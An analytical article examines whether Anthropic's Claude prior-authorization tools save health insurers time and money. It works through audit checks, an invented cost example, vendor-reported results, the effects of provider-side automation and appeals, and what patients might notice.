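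A payer can save time by combining the first two checks. If the software picks requests at random and the reviewer decides on each before seeing Claude's answer, the approvals among them can also serve as the audit sample. Someone else should settle any disagreements, because the reviewer may be wrong.

A small payer could start with 20 approvals and 20 planted errors, which would take about 15 hours plus the reviewers' time on the planted cases. Forty cases are too few to prove that Claude is safe, but enough to reveal a serious problem before it affects hundreds of patients. The payer should repeat the checks whenever it changes the model, the rubric or a coverage policy, since earlier results may no longer apply.

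## Deciding whether the tools save time and money

Checking Claude's work takes staff time, and Anthropic's savings figures seem to leave that time out. In the main file of the prior authorization skill, Anthropic promises to cut a review from 30–60 minutes to under five and to enable "auto-approval for 40-60% of clear-cut cases". It gives no timed trial, customer results or other evidence for either claim.

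The same file estimates three to four minutes for stage one and one to two for stage two, or four to six minutes in total, so a slower run would miss the five-minute target. The estimates probably cover only Claude's part, because a reviewer could hardly read four PDFs and check every criterion in that time.

The approval claim is ambiguous. Its literal meaning is that 40 to 60 percent of clear-cut requests are approved automatically. If 6,000 of a payer's 10,000 requests were clear-cut, that would be 2,400 to 3,600 automatic approvals. But Anthropic may have meant that clear-cut cases make up 40 to 60 percent of all requests and are all approved automatically, which would be 4,000 to 6,000 approvals.

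Anthropic's README lists the benefits as consistent decisions, structured documentation and more time for complex cases, but gives no numbers. It also requires a person to confirm, reject or override every recommendation, which rules out automatic approval. A payer that wanted automatic approval would have to rewrite the skill, and might breach Anthropic's usage policy.

### A payer with 10,000 requests a year

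In this invented example, a payer's staff spend 45 minutes on each of 10,000 requests a year, or 7,500 hours. Their time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute.

If Claude prepares each case and the reviewer still needs 15 minutes, the total falls to 2,500 hours. If the reviewer needs 40 minutes because they must read the whole packet to check safely for omissions, the total falls to about 6,700 hours.

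The payer also has to cover the cost of the model. In CHI-Bench, the simulated clinic and insurer from May 2026, Chen and colleagues paid an average of $1.30 per try for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $6.47 for Opus 4.6 and $9.91 for Opus 4.7. A run of the skill may cost less, because those agents handled whole cases alone, in around 70 to 80 steps. Newer models have different prices.

Pended requests take more time and money because someone has to review them again. Suppose staff used to pend 2,500 requests a year, and the skill's default mode raises that to 4,000. If each second review takes 15 minutes, the 1,500 extra pends take 375 hours of the payer's staff time. Claude also has to run again on all 4,000, for a total of 14,000 runs.

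| Reviewer's time per request | Hours for first reviews | Hours including extra pends | Net saving with Sonnet 4.6 | Net saving with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes, without Claude | 7,500 | 7,500 | – | – |
| 40 minutes | 6,667 | 7,042 | $9,300 | Loss of $63,100 |
| 15 minutes | 2,500 | 2,875 | $259,300 | $186,900 |
| 5 minutes | 833 | 1,208 | $359,300 | $286,900 |

At 15 minutes, the payer saves a lot with either model. At 40 minutes, it roughly breaks even with the cheap model and loses money with the expensive one. The table excludes software licenses, setup and audits. One round of the checks costed earlier would take about 280 hours, or $16,800, which would turn the $9,300 saving into a loss.

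It also leaves out the clinics' time. If a clinic takes 20 minutes to answer each additional pend, clinics spend another 500 hours that don't appear in the payer's accounts.

The starting figure of 45 minutes matters just as much. Ochsner Health, a Louisiana health system that uses software from Latent to prepare drug authorizations, reports review times of four to five minutes, "75% faster than industry benchmarks", which implies a benchmark of 16 to 20 minutes. That benchmark is for a provider's work on drug requests, so it may not apply to a payer. But if the payer's reviews take 20 minutes and Claude cuts them to 15, the gross saving is $50,000, the same as going from 45 to 40.

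A payer should therefore time its own reviews before it buys anything. It could then randomly assign incoming requests to the old process or the new one for a few weeks. If review times typically vary by about 20 minutes around the average, 200 requests in each group would measure the difference to within about four minutes, which is precise enough to distinguish an average review time of 15 minutes from one of 40. The measured time should include the second look at any pended request, because otherwise a process that pends too many requests will appear faster than it is.

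### Plans announced since the launch

The largest deal so far is with Optum, the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that sells software and services to payers and providers. Becker's *Optum partners with Anthropic* reports that Optum confirmed the partnership on 13 July 2026 and said it would "reduce the administrative burden", with AI supporting clinical judgment, not replacing it. Sandeep Dadlani, who runs Optum Insight, wrote on LinkedIn that the company was deploying Claude to take administrative work off its teams and make everyday interactions clearer.

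Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic bets bigger on healthcare with Optum tie-up, UST integration* reports that Optum named no specific uses and gave no timeline. Anthropic's remarks in the article are about a different deal with the technology company UST, which is adding Claude to CarePath. Payers and providers use CarePath for claims and care coordination. Anthropic said a person will approve every recommended action before it reaches a member.

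Even if Optum later reports savings, it may be hard to tell how much Claude contributed. Becker's reports that UnitedHealth plans to spend $3 billion on AI this year and next and already has more than 1,000 AI uses in operation. In April, Optum also expanded a partnership with Google on payer operations (Optum, 2026).

Humana and Ochsner have gone further with a pilot that uses AI in Ochsner's record system and authorization workflow to largely automate requests, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported on 4 December in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*. Humana is already talking with other health systems that want the technology.

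The model behind the pilot could come from any of several companies, so the pilot can't be counted as a Claude deployment without confirmation. Humana has worked with Google Cloud on AI for its call centers, and Ochsner already uses Latent for drug requests. Also, "largely automate" describes how the process works, and a request in an automated process can still wait for a decision.

### Results so far

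Two of the customers that Anthropic named at the launch have published figures, and neither figure is about prior authorization.

Anthropic says 85 percent of clinicians at Banner Health, a hospital system, reported working faster and more accurately, according to eMarketer's *Anthropic debuts Claude for Healthcare as competition heats up in medical AI*. The clinicians were judging their own work, and nobody timed them. In a case study, Anthropic describes the tool, BannerWise, as a general assistant with document upload and a library of prompts. Banner runs it in its own Amazon cloud, so it didn't need the January skills or connectors.

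Elation Health makes a record system for primary care. Anthropic's *Elation Health delivers faster clinical insights with Claude* reports that the median time to a first insight in chart review fell by 61 percent, from 26 seconds to about 10. Sixteen seconds matter to a doctor between patients, and use of the feature doubled after the switch to Claude. But the figure measures how quickly the software responds, not how long the doctor spends on the chart.

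The closest results to the payer's example come from Optum's own review tool, the InterQual Auth Accelerator, which finds the relevant clinical facts in a provider's records and shows them to a reviewer. HIT Consultant reports that review time fell by 56 percent in early results. At that rate, a 45-minute review would take about 20 minutes, which is much closer to the 15-minute row than to the 40-minute one. Optum has an interest in the number and does not attribute it to Claude.

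Most payers that use the accelerator still have a person make every decision, although the tool can automate approvals (Becker's *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers*). Optum's John Kontor said the company does "not and will not automate denials". Aetna reports that its AI system cut claims processing time by more than 20 percent.

About half of all requests can be approved automatically, which is the more generous reading of Anthropic's claim. Zarefsky (2024) reported in *With the EHR, half of prior authorizations get instant approval* that Ochsner reached that level in 2024 by connecting its record system to payers. By November 2026, Humana and the record-system vendor athenahealth were resolving more than 70 percent of electronic requests without staff, according to Pennic (2026) in *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic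 Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians*.

These figures suggest that much of the gain comes from connecting the two sides' computers, though they don't show that Claude would do as well. A payer that compares Claude with faxes and phone calls would credit the model with savings that an ordinary electronic connection could provide. A fairer comparison is between an electronic connection that uses Claude and one that doesn't.

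### Saved minutes and shorter waits

In November, Syed Mohiuddin of Anthropic argued for putting paperwork ahead of autonomous action. He was giving his own view, not describing product plans. Deans reports that he expects the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk, and to come only after developers check whether a system has enough reliable information and how it responds to a user who steers it toward an answer. Both checks apply to coverage reviews, because packets are often incomplete and the clinic that assembles one wants an approval.

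Deans also cites a randomized trial of two tools that write a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. Among 238 outpatient physicians, one tool cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with usual care, and the other made no significant difference. Writing notes is a different job from reviewing coverage, but these figures, unlike the vendors', come from a trial with a comparison group. A 9.5 percent cut would shorten a 45-minute review to about 41 minutes, slightly worse than the 40-minute row in the table.

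Reducing the work per request may not shorten the patient's wait. Suppose a request sits in a queue for four days and then takes 45 minutes to review. Cutting the review to 15 minutes barely changes the wait unless the payer uses the time saved to clear the queue. If the payer cuts its staff in the same proportion instead, the request still waits four days.

Payers have a strong reason to use the time these tools save to cut costs. Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity plan in September that includes automation and making employees more efficient (Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*). A payer could use some of the time to cut costs and some to decide requests faster, so it should report the days from request to decision separately from the staff hours.

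### When both sides automate

Providers are buying similar tools. *R1 drills down on AI prior authorizations with Humata buy* (Hughes, 2026) reports that R1, which handles billing for hospitals, bought Humata Health in August for its record of speeding up authorizations. Optum sells to both insurers and providers, so it can profit whichever side gains.

The clinic's software and the payer's software may mostly create work for each other. Prior authorization probably saves money partly because the hassle of asking discourages some requests. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that prescriptions for restricted drugs dropped, and some of that drop may have come from doctors who never asked for approval. If Claude can write a request in a minute, more doctors will ask, including some with weak cases. The payer will then have more requests to review and a reason to demand more evidence, and the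 clinic's software will respond with longer submissions.

How much this would hurt the payer depends on how long it takes to review each request. In the invented example, a payer that needs 15 minutes per request could handle three times as many requests before using up its 7,500 hours. If it needs 40 minutes, a 12.5 percent increase would use up those hours.

Appeals could grow much faster than requests, because people appealed only about 470,000 of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. If software made appeals almost free and providers contested half of all denials, plans would have to decide about two million appeals. In the inspector general's sample, 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's rules. At that rate, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denied requests met them. Even if providers appealed all of those, roughly three in four of the two million appeals would contest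 a denial that followed the rules.

That would be a lot of extra work, but some of it would be useful. Even if all of the roughly 380,000 reversals in 2024 had gone to requests that met the rules from the start, about 150,000 such requests would have stayed denied. Cheap appeals would help some of those patients. A study mentioned in Becker's *Humana's insurance leader is retiring* (2025) found that health plans lose nearly half of the cases that reach independent medical review, so a payer can't assume new appeals will be weak.

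There is little research on the two-sided problem. Mello and colleagues warn about AI and the incentive to deny or delay, but mainly on the insurers' side. Chen and colleagues experimented with a provider's agent and a payer's agent, and their results give more reason to expect stalled cases than endless argument.

Optimists reply that both sides waste time on incomplete requests, so a tool that completes them helps everyone. Electronic requests already save providers an average of 14 minutes each, according to an industry index cited in TechTarget's *Prior authorization automation hinges on human connection*. Ochsner hopes AI agents will go further by finding the relevant information and packaging it for the payer. Humana says that since January 2026 it has decided at least 95 percent of complete electronic requests within one business day. That figure excludes requests with missing documents.

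The likelier outcome seems to depend on whether the payer discloses its criteria before the clinic sends the request. If the payer has disclosed that it requires physical therapy notes, the clinic's software can attach them or alert the surgeon that they're missing. Without the criteria, the software will send everything that might persuade the payer. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts and Tufts Medicine are trying the cooperative approach in a joint project to automate authorizations (Pennic (2026), in *Blue Cross MA and Tufts Medicine Partner with Humata Health and NEHEN*).

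If software can approve 70 percent of requests without human review, some of those services may not need prior authorization at all. Dropping a requirement saves payers and providers all of the work and needs no model. Humana announced a "gold card" program for 2026 that waives some requirements for providers with a good record. A payer may still want to keep a requirement because it discourages unnecessary orders, but faster reviews add little to that benefit.

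### What patients would notice

If the payer and the hospital cooperate, a patient who needs a knee replacement could learn from the surgeon's office before she leaves that her plan has approved the operation, or that it needs a note from her physical therapist. She might never get a letter about it.

If the two systems work against each other, she may get a quick denial, a quick appeal and several letters that each ask for something slightly different. Her operation could then happen later than it would today, even though every step would be faster. Faulty automation can also delay her operation. Medicare's trial of AI review has already produced backlogs, and in July CMS ordered one of its AI vendors to submit a corrective action plan, according to Becker's *Optum is partnering with Anthropic + Elevance loses another No Surprises lawsuit* (2026).

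She may also notice no difference. If the payer keeps the savings and the queue stays the same length, her request will wait as long as before, even though the reviewer spends 15 minutes on it instead of 45.
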